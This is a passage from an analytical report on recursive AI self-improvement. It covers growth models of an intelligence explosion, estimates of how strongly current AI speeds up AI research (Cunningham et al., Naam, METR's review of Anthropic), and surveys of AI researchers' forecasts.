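If the two values are swapped, so that λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, p falls from 1.2 to 0.8. Each doubling then takes 1.15 times as long as the one before. The tenth takes about 3.5 years, and all ten together take about twenty years. Growth never stops, but it falls further and further behind any exponential.

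The literature uses the letter r for two different quantities. Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which this report calls p. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, whose 2025 paper argued that AI research on software alone could cause an explosion, use it for the ratio λ/β, as this report does. This ratio is how many times efficiency doubles over the long run for each doubling of research effort. Both p and r are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so either one can be used to tell whether growth accelerates.

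The value of r alone doesn't determine how quickly progress would speed up. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, r is 1.5 and p is 1.2. With λ at 0.3 and β at 0.1, r is 3, but p is still 1.2 and successive doublings shorten at the same rate as before.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* states the condition more generally, using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it. For example, if 1 per cent more efficiency raises AI capabilities by 0.5 per cent, and 1 per cent more capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.6 per cent, the loop has a strength of 0.3. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1. In the simple model, existing algorithms affect the discovery of new ones directly, with a strength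 of 1 − β, and through AI labour, with a strength of λ. These two strengths add up to p.

The elasticities can change as AI improves, so progress could accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating. The economists think this is likely, but they also think even a temporary acceleration would be notable.

### What the exponent leaves out

The exponent describes how the pace of growth changes, but not how fast growth starts or how far it can go. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) therefore adds two quantities to Eth and Davidson's analysis: the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, and the distance to the limits of what better software can achieve.

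The initial speed-up can matter more than the exponent p. Suppose p is 0.8, but automation makes research ten times faster at the start. Ten doublings then take two years rather than twenty. With p at 1.2 and no initial speed-up, the same progress takes 5.8 years. Growth in the first case slows from the beginning and never reaches infinity, but a government would find it much harder to keep up with. If software could improve only a thousandfold before it hit a limit, growth in both cases would end there, before the second reached its singularity.

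In this model, a value of r below 1 rules out self-sustaining acceleration from software alone, but it doesn't rule out several years of progress in a few months.

Like standard growth models, the model also assumes that λ stays constant however many researchers there are, so every doubling of the workforce has the same proportional effect, whether it adds a thousand researchers or a billion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible, because extra researchers speed up progress only if someone can divide the research into useful tasks, have people or machines do them at the same time, and combine the results. The article still says that automating research would probably produce a technological explosion.

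If λ falls as the workforce grows, an explosion could undermine itself. In the example above, growth would accelerate until the resulting abundance of AI labour pushed λ below 0.4, and then slow down.

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, gave a reason to expect the opposite. Two scientists who hardly communicate produce about twice as much as one, but scientists who communicate well produce far more, even though they must put their thoughts into words. The parts of one large machine could share everything in complete detail. Solomonoff therefore thought that a machine with n times the processing capacity would produce much more than n times as much science, which corresponds to λ above 1.

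Both could be right at different scales. Close communication might make the first few hundred AI researchers more productive together than apart, while the billionth would still have trouble finding useful work. But Solomonoff's argument can't justify a constant λ above 1 at every workforce size, and an explosion would increase the workforce enormously.

Shortages of other inputs can also limit the effect of AI labour. The nine economists consider human labour, data, and computing power for experiments, for training and for running the AI researchers. How much a shortage matters depends on how well one input can replace another. Suppose that research depends equally on labour and experimental computing power, so that both must double to have the effect that doubling labour alone had before. The exponent on labour then falls from 0.6 to 0.3. With β at 0.4, p falls from 1.2 to 0.9, and the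 acceleration disappears. If AI labour couldn't replace experiments at all, extra researchers would eventually contribute nothing. However, more efficient algorithms might allow more experiments on the same chips, which would restore part of the loop.

### Why efficiency is not intelligence

In the worked example, the AI researchers start out as good as human ones. They become cheaper to run, so there are more of them, but they do not become more intelligent. Ord says the model describes an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a labour explosion.

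He thinks it may still give a lower bound on what would happen, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and the best strategy would presumably combine the two. This is reasonable if the AI systems can already do everything research requires. If they lack some ability, such as judging which questions are worth asking, running more of them may not supply it, and the model could overstate growth.

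Even unlimited efficiency might leave gaps in what AI systems can do. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a system practises on tasks whose answers a program can check. Ord points out that in fields where nobody has a clean way to score the output, performance may plateau regardless of computing power. The economists similarly distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. AI systems could get much better at optimising algorithms, and so speed up their own development, without becoming equally useful in the rest of the economy.

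A measure can also go to infinity because of how it is defined. For example, as a system approaches perfect reliability, the average time between its mistakes goes to infinity, but the share of tasks it gets right only rises to 100 per cent. Physicists call an infinity that comes from the choice of measurement a coordinate singularity. Here it would mean that the system makes no mistakes on the test, and the system may be no better at other tasks.

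So the model supports the claim that research labour could multiply very fast, but p above 1 for efficiency doesn't imply that intelligence will grow without limit. Concluding that superintelligence would follow requires a further argument about what all this labour could discover.

### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

When the growth rate has the form A^p, growth is either exponential or slower, or it reaches infinity at a finite date. These are the only outcomes because the function is a power of A, which is convenient but only one of many possibilities. Ord examines other functions.

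Suppose that dA/dt = A · log A. The proportional growth rate is then log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But A is still finite at every date, because its logarithm grows only exponentially, which makes A a double exponential. If the logarithm doubles every year, for instance, A goes from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million.

To find out whether growth reaches infinity, one can add up the time needed for each small gain. If A rises at a rate f(A), a small gain dA takes dA/f(A) of time. The total time to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level upwards. Growth is singular if this total is finite and f(A) stays positive, so that A never gets stuck on the way. With A · log A, the total is infinite. Ord's calculations include the following cases, where T is the date of the singularity:

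| Rate of improvement, f(A) | A grows roughly as | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| √A | t² | No |
| A | e^t | No |
| A · log A | e^(e^t) | No |
| A · (log A)² | e^(1/(T−t)) | Yes |
| A^1.001 | 1/(T−t)^1000 | Yes |
| A² | 1/(T−t) | Yes |

A growth rate of A · log A could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose slowly as their number grew, in proportion to log A. Kurzweil preferred this form in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. In this model, unlike his model described earlier, the feedback itself produces the double exponential.

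Ord thinks the range between exponential and singular growth is narrow in equations of this kind, and that a little duplication or fishing-out could push growth out of it. The range is much wider when the equations account for the time each round of improvement takes.

This analysis also helps with the problem of scale raised by chess ratings. If a quantity goes to infinity on some date, its logarithm does too, on the same date. Researchers can therefore disagree about whether to use a measure or its logarithm and still agree about whether growth is singular.

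### How long each round takes

In differential equations, feedback is continuous, so a gain in efficiency speeds up research at once. In practice, someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time, by analogy with generations in a population or an epidemic.

If the generation time is constant, growth can't reach a singularity, however large the gains. Suppose each round takes three months and adds the square of the current level, A. Starting from 1, A rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after fifteen months. With continuous feedback, the same rule would give p = 2 and a singularity. But only a finite number of three-month rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is never infinite. The same holds if generation times vary but never fall below some minimum.

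Ord's Singularity Theorem states exactly what is needed. Growth in steps reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.
- The gains add up to infinity, so that the rounds carry A past every level.

Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. Suppose the nth round takes 1/n years. The rounds keep getting shorter, but 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite total, so there is no singularity even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, the total is finite, and there is a singularity even if the nth round adds only 1/n to A.

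The second process would add only about 14 units to A in its first million rounds. The first process would pull ahead almost immediately and stay ahead for decades. Whether growth is singular depends on its behavior in the limit, so it can be a poor guide to what happens in any period that people would live through.

The best-known example of shrinking generation times comes from Solomonoff's idea that AI could do the research behind Moore's law. In Ord's simplified version, successive doublings of computing speed take 2, 1, ½, … years, as in Chalmers's illustration. Because the gains don't shrink and the times have a finite total, computing speed reaches infinity at the end of year 4.

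Solomonoff himself used continuous equations and started from a slower trend. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that it would halve every two years once AI had doubled the size of the computer science community. Spending on machines would enlarge that community further, which would make machines cheaper still. If one year's spending, at the initial prices, bought machines equal to the whole human computer science community, the model reached infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it took about eleven years, and with a hundredth about twenty-one and a half. Spending a hundredth as much thus increased the time to the singularity less than fivefold, because the falling price of computing drove most of the growth.

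He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and instead predicted growth of at least a hundredfold in the eleven-year case. The weaker part of his model is the assumption that a research community of constant size can keep halving costs forever, which in Jones's terms sets β to 0. The eighteenfold fall in semiconductor research productivity, which Thorstad cites, is strong evidence against this assumption.

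Moravec found that infinitely many generations of machines could fit into a finite time even if their speed didn't grow exponentially. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, and the first takes two years, all the generations together take about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total time has no limit, though the first thousand generations would take only about fifteen years.

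All these models let the generation time keep falling forever. Suppose instead that no round in the series of 2, 1, ½ … years can take less than three months. The first four doublings end after 3.75 years, when computing speed is sixteen times its starting level. From then on, every doubling takes three months. At the end of year 4, when the original series reached infinity, speed is thirty-two times its starting level. It then grows sixteenfold every year, to 512 times the starting level after year 5 and 8,192 times after year 6. This is very fast but ordinary exponential growth.

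The time each loop takes almost certainly has a floor. Ord notes that loops in AI research range from seconds to decades. A system can rewrite its scaffold, the software that connects a model to tools and organises its work, in seconds. Better methods of training a model take months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. But a short loop improves only a small part of what makes AI better at research. A system that kept rewriting its scaffold without changing the model would probably soon run out of improvements.

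Eth and Davidson considered a more powerful loop, in which AI speeds up the training of its successors. If each generation shortened training enough, the time between generations would approach zero. Eth and Davidson don't claim that the improvements could continue indefinitely, and Ord expects training time to reach a minimum, which would end the period of singular growth.

### The phases of an explosion and its ceilings

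Combining a minimum generation time with an upper limit on capability gives the sequence that Ord finds plausible. At first, people do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. Then AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls. This raises the growth rate, so growth is faster than exponential until the generation time reaches its minimum. Growth then becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate than before AI took over, and finally slows as capability approaches its limit.

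In this account, a model in which growth reaches infinity applies only to the second phase. It might fit that phase well, but it would fail once rounds of self-improvement stopped getting shorter, which might happen long before AI was close to any limit on intelligence.

The sequence also depends on each round improving capability by the same proportion. If each round added a fixed amount, growth would become linear once the generation time reached its minimum. If the gains grew fast enough from round to round, growth would stay faster than exponential until the ceiling took effect.

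Ord describes several places where the ceiling might be:

- The limits of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't predict some chaotic systems.
- The limits of the resources available. The solar system has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
- The limits of a kind of hardware. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer.
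- The limits of a kind of algorithm. Similarly, the best neural network may fall far short of the best program for the same chips.
- The limits of training data, which contain little information about some skills, especially those that people can't put into words.
- Limitations of the AI that starts the process, which could stop it before it reaches any of the others.

Writers who assume that an explosion would end at perfect rationality are considering only the first of these ceilings. If one of the lower ones applies, two explosions that began with different systems could end at different levels. The resulting machines might be excellent researchers in some fields and mediocre in others.

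In Jones's equation, A keeps rising forever, even when p is well below 1. A ceiling requires another term that eventually cancels the growth, for example because the systems become too complex to improve. That term would be negligible at first, so fitting a model to the start of an explosion would give little information about where it would end.

### Adding chips and money

So far, we have assumed a fixed amount of computing power. But AI could also help design better chips and build more of them, and a richer economy could pay for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of sectors in which research and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive. Higher output also pays for further research, which adds an economic feedback loop to the technological ones. Growth becomes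 explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns to ideas.

A version with only two sectors shows how they can sustain an acceleration together when neither could alone. Suppose that each doubling of research effort on software yields 0.7 doublings of efficiency, so r is 0.7, and that each doubling of effort on chips yields 0.5 doublings of computing power. The amount of AI labour is the product of efficiency and computing power, so doubling research effort in both sectors yields 0.7 + 0.5, or 1.2, doublings of labour. Growth accelerates because labour more than doubles each time research effort doubles.

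An estimate of r below 1 for software therefore doesn't rule out an explosion caused by AI. The economic loop lowers the requirement further, because companies could use the extra income to buy more chips even if no one found a way to make better ones. That income might also relieve some of the bottlenecks described earlier, since it can pay for experiments and data.

In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. That condition is demanding because the remaining tasks may be the hardest to automate, possibly including physical work in mines and factories.

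Ord's point about generation time is especially relevant here. The loops that run through chip-making and the wider economy make acceleration more likely, but they are also the slowest. A software improvement can spread to every copy of a system almost at once, while a new chip design needs a factory, and a new factory takes years to build. If software research could not sustain an acceleration without these loops, it would have to wait for them. Growth might still be explosive by an economist's definition, with the proportional growth rate still rising, but its pace would depend on the speed of construction rather than the speed at which machines think.

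## How strong is the self-improvement loop in current AI research?

AI systems already speed up AI research, but how much is disputed. The most detailed public estimate, from September 2026, puts the feedback loop at a little over half the strength needed to sustain an acceleration without more people or chips. That estimate depends on rough guesses, and plausible alternative guesses put the loop anywhere from about a seventh of the required strength to slightly above it.

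In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its Claude models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. This speedup is large, but a self-improvement loop too weak to sustain itself could still produce it.

### The threshold of 15 per cent

The September estimate comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose lead author is Tom Cunningham of METR. He and his eight co-authors rearrange the condition for self-sustaining acceleration so that it depends on three quantities:

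return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research, r, is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If both have grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. A 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues found that efficiency triples each year. The economists assume that research effort has also tripled each year, because the staff of leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. On that assumption, the two growth rates are equal and r is 1.

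Cunningham and his co-authors measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's overall score for how capable a model is. In Epoch's data, a model's score rises by about 4.5 points each time the computing power used to train it doubles. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. Because they define capability as the exponential of the ECI score, the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency is 6.5. Another scale would change this elasticity, but it would also change the effect of capability on research effort in the opposite direction, leaving the product of the two the same.

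With an r of 1 and an elasticity of 6.5, the remaining quantity, the gain in research productivity from each extra ECI point, has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Suppose that efficiency doubles and AI systems gain 4.5 points. The remaining problems are harder, so with an r of 1, research effort has to double to keep progress at the same pace. Gains of about 15 per cent a point, compounded over 4.5 points, roughly double it.

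The economists then compare this threshold with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores sixteen points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not shown conclusively that AI helped engineers. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over sixteen points is about 9 per cent a point. At that rate, a 4.5-point gain raises research effort by slightly less than half, but the threshold requires it to double. The loop therefore has about 56 per cent of the required strength.

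The 9 per cent is an average over a period that began with tools of doubtful value, so the latest points may be worth more than the early ones. Cunningham and his co-authors think the return has been rising. For example, they say the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that AI progress was probably not accelerating in a self-sustaining way, but they don't rule out that it could in the near future.

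### How much the inputs could change the answer

The fourfold gain is the weakest input. The economists think it is very likely too high and write that they have almost no evidence on how research effort responds to capability. The survey also comes from the documentation of Claude Mythos Preview, while the sixteen points are for a different model, Opus 4.8. Even if the engineers were right about their own work, total research effort would rise less than fourfold, because research also needs experiments that take time and computing power.

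People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, summarised in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, sixteen experienced programmers carried out 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The slowdown is only of historical interest because the tools date from early 2025, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI speeds up their work.

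Repeating the trial has become difficult. METR (2026) concluded that its second study probably missed the most active users of AI, mainly because programmers now expect so much help from AI that fewer will take part on the study's terms. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse. Some participants also said they attempted different kinds of tasks when they had AI agents. Self-reports therefore remain the main evidence, although METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of an earlier Anthropic staff survey.

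The value of r is also uncertain. Ho's 2024 figure covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Later estimates of annual efficiency growth for the whole training process range from 3.5-fold to tenfold. If research effort triples each year, r would be between 1.1 and 2.1. The table shows how the result changes with the inputs. The table's gains of 1.4 and 2 times are the ends of the range that technical workers reported in a May 2026 METR survey.

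| Productivity gain over sixteen ECI points | Yearly growth in efficiency | Strength of the loop (above 1 is self-sustaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 0.56 |
| 2 times | 3 times | 0.28 |
| 1.4 times | 3 times | 0.14 |
| 4 times | 10 times | 1.18 |
| 2 times | 10 times | 0.59 |

The acceleration would be self-sustaining under the assumptions in the fourth row, but these combine the highest estimate of algorithmic progress with a productivity figure that even the people who use it distrust. Research effort may also have grown more than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and his co-authors leave this out because they think the share of spending was still small. Including it would lower r unless efficiency had also grown faster.

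Older studies of research returns don't settle the question. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho surveyed estimation methods in 2024, and Eth and Davidson examined the evidence for AI software in 2025. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, neither found that existing algorithms help researchers discover new ones enough to sustain an acceleration without other feedback loops. In Jones's terms, β is not negative, but r can still be above 1 because it also depends on λ, the gain from adding researchers.

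The same caution applies to a model by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they found that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find and that each unit of progress costs more than the last.

### Naam's estimate

The futurist and science-fiction author Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he claims that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. This puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2, while Cunningham's 0.56 would need to rise only 1.8-fold.

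The two estimates can differ this much because nobody has measured how much AI adds to research. With the rest of Cunningham's calibration unchanged, a productivity gain of 1.3 to 1.6 times instead of four times over the sixteen points produces Naam's range.

Cunningham and his co-authors describe a method that doesn't rely on surveys and can also give a low figure. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, the share it spends on running AI systems shows how much an increase in AI labour would add to research effort. An older Epoch study implies that one more ECI point is worth about as much as running 16 to 35 per cent more copies of the same system. If a company spends a tenth of its research budget on running AI, one more ECI point therefore adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort, and the loop has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2.

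The one-tenth figure is only an illustration, since the economists found no public data on the real share. By this method, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold. With the lower value of an ECI point, even the whole budget would fall slightly short. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the fourfold survey figure. But the method also has weaknesses, because it derives the value of an ECI point by combining two studies of older models, and because companies that have only just begun to use AI researchers may be spending far less on them than they should.

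Naam's most concrete evidence is a set of internal research tasks that OpenAI graded by how long a person would need to do them. OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86 per cent of the time on tasks of less than fifteen minutes. Naam estimates that they succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of roughly fifteen minutes. In METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview reached the same 80 per cent success rate on coding tasks of about three hours. Naam acknowledges that the tasks and models differ, but he is right that benchmarks can greatly overstate how well AI does real research.

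The OpenAI data are weaker evidence about the strength of the loop, because they measure what AI can do alone. A researcher who has to correct an AI system twice in an afternoon may still finish in half the time. The data show that OpenAI was not close to full automation in July 2026, but AI assistance could greatly speed up a company's research long before that research is fully automated.

In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that running many agents in parallel won't make up for the weak loop. He thinks that more agents help a company solve many problems sooner, but that the gains on harder problems diminish very quickly and may stop altogether. This challenges the assumption that a larger AI workforce would keep producing proportionate gains, an assumption that matters more for an intelligence explosion than for the current pace of research.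 Naam accepts that the experimental data are thin and that better ways of dividing up research could change his conclusion.

### Is computing power a bottleneck?

A shortage of experiments could limit automated research, and experiments already use a lot of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments and other work.

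In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out whether research labour can replace experiments. They examined how companies' spending responded to changes in the price of labour relative to computing power. Labour and computing power can probably substitute for each other if companies readily shift spending towards whichever becomes cheaper, but if companies keep using both in about the same proportions, additional AI researchers would soon be held up by a shortage of chips. The findings were inconclusive, partly because nobody is sure whether larger models need correspondingly larger experiments. If they do, the number of useful experiments may hardly rise even when a company buys many more chips.

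In a more direct test in July 2026, Cunningham and colleagues measured how much AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, as they spent more money. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up. The agents found their first improvements for much less, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars. They seem to have used up the easy ideas, and further spending did not lead them to harder ones. The agents' results come from a single run on one small problem, so they can't show where the limit lies for a large company's research. They do suggest that buying more AI labour with the same abilities would not be enough to keep the loop going.

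### What the developers report

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI R&D Claude carries out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, and Anthropic says that Claude "leads". Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, but none that Anthropic measured was at AL5.

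Anthropic derived these figures from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work by AI. Other companies don't publish the same measure, so nobody can yet compare Anthropic with them.

The index also measures who does the work, not how much faster it goes. If the 26 per cent had once taken 26 per cent of everyone's time and now took none, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the other tasks, or smaller, because people still have to supervise. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the index, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and full automation is close by the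 end of that year. Even if this proved right, progress would keep accelerating only if the returns to automated research were high enough.

For its report of 5 November 2026, METR's researchers spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. They estimate that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that the pace has doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

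METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for around 80 per cent of the current acceleration, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Staff told the researchers that AI mostly helps people and seldom makes advances by itself.

METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's own estimates because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more in its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, without claiming a doubling, and about 1.7 times in its later documentation for Haiku 5.5. The inclusion of unreleased models may also explain part of the disagreement with Naam, who saw no sign of faster progress. Someone who looks only at public models can still argue that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no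 change of pace.

AI progress can double in pace without a self-sustaining loop. Suppose the loop has a strength of 0.5 and that staff and computing power keep growing as before. Each extra unit of progress then leads to another half unit, which leads to a quarter, and so on. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2, so progress settles at twice its old pace. In Cunningham's model, a loop with a constant strength s below 1 eventually multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − s). His estimate of 0.56 gives 2.3 times the old pace, while Naam's range gives 1.1 to 1.25 times.

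If AI caused 80 per cent of the 1.9-fold acceleration, the multiplier was about 1.7 and the strength of the loop about 0.4. METR's report therefore supports Cunningham's figure better than Naam's. It can't exclude either, because the sudden automation of many tasks could double the pace for a while even with a weak loop, and a loop stronger than 1 would also double the pace before raising it further.

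Outsiders can't check most of METR's evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, and he promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

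Anthropic also has a financial interest in how fast it appears to be moving. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that the company planned to sell shares to the public later that month. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. It concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, so it did not simply endorse the company's account.

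The most dramatic numbers come from informal polls of Anthropic staff, which METR considers very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's productivity is not the pace of a whole company. Staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double what they had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5. Taken literally, such a jump would meet Cunningham's threshold if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher.

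The researchers saw no bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. They aren't confident, since their view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Their assessment is weak evidence against the worry about experiments, and it applies to one company for one year.

### Narrow and broad acceleration

METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, which are easy to check. According to Infobae, METR warned that the index could therefore exaggerate the real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

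AI should improve fastest at tasks whose results can be checked automatically, because a system can practise them without waiting for a person or a physical experiment. Few automatic tests exist for managing a hospital or judging which research question is worth a year's work.

The feedback loop needs only capabilities that help to improve algorithms, which Cunningham et al. call narrow capabilities. Broad capabilities, which raise output in the wider economy, could keep improving at the old pace or more slowly.

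Suppose the growth exponent p for algorithmic efficiency is 1.2, so efficiency accelerates. Suppose also that the link to broad capabilities weakens as AI improves, and that each 1 per cent gain in efficiency reduces the response of broad capabilities to further gains by 0.3 per cent. In the economists' model, broad capabilities accelerate only if p minus 0.3 exceeds 1. Here the result is 0.9, so they do not accelerate. This could happen if further progress outside research required data that better algorithms can't supply.

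Even the narrow acceleration might be short. If training a model depends on two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI cuts the amount one of them uses to almost nothing, training becomes only about twice as efficient. The acceleration then ends unless AI also improves the other process. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can at most double its speed.

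AI has had little visible effect on the wider economy so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. These answers are compatible with rapid progress in an AI company's own research, especially if most firms do work that is hard to check automatically.

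The division between narrow and broad may not last. An AI system searching only for better benchmark scores could discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning while in use. Either discovery would help with work in which data are scarce. Cunningham and his co-authors consider this possible but expect narrow capabilities to accelerate first. In that case, mathematics and software could change very quickly while most other work changed much more slowly.

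## What do expert forecasts and economic history say about the probability?

Nobody has measured the self-improvement loop well enough to settle whether it will cause an intelligence explosion, so people who want a probability often turn to expert opinion or the history of economic growth. In surveys, AI researchers have given about even odds to an argument that an explosion could follow once AI does nearly all research. Their answers are a good reason to take the idea seriously, but researchers have a poor record on easier forecasts about AI. Economic history is weaker evidence. Growth has sped up enormously at least twice, but that doesn't show whether it will do so again.

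### What researchers think about an explosion

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys, with responses from 738 and 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI venues.

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked each participant one of three questions about an intelligence explosion following "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. One question asked how likely this argument was to be "broadly correct": if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and in less than five years this loop could make technological progress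 more than ten times faster. The other two questions asked for probabilities at two dates.

| What participants judged | Median answer |
|---|---|
| The argument for an explosion is broadly correct | About even (41–60%) |
| Global technological progress is dramatically faster 2 years after HLMI | 20% |
| The same, 30 years after HLMI | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than humans at all professions 2 years after HLMI | 10% |
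| The same, 30 years after HLMI | 60% |

Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an explosion overall but gave it substantial credence. The answers fit a slow takeoff better than a fast one. The median researcher thought vastly superhuman AI was more likely than not within thirty years of HLMI, which would satisfy Chalmers's "soon after". The respondents Müller and Bostrom surveyed in 2012 and 2013 also expected superintelligence less than thirty years after human-level AI (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2025).

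The even odds in the first row are harder to interpret. The argument's conclusion is only that the loop *could* make progress ten times faster, and a researcher might accept that while thinking it unlikely. The argument also starts with AI doing nearly all research, so someone who doubts this will ever happen could still call it correct. Researchers may also disagree widely, since a median of "about even" is compatible with nearly half of them giving the argument less than 20 per cent.

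Another answer in the survey fits badly with the argument. In their 2024 preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked researchers how much less AI progress there would have been over the past decade if any one of five inputs had been halved. The researchers thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have reduced progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have reduced it the least. Yet researcher effort is the input that automated research would multiply. If the researchers are right, a large increase in AI labour might achieve less than the argument assumes. The estimates are rough, though. So many people answered exactly 0 or 100 per cent that Grace and colleagues suspected some had misunderstood the question, and the effect of losing half the workforce is a poor guide to what happens when it grows a thousandfold.

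AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The researchers' median estimate was a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, but about a quarter of them put the chance at 25 per cent or more.

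Nine in ten invitees did not reply, so the results could be misleading if people who care about the long-run future of AI are more likely to respond. Grace and colleagues checked for this in the 2023 round and found that most groups responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but it does not rule out the bias, because two researchers of the same age and rank can still differ in how seriously they take the subject.

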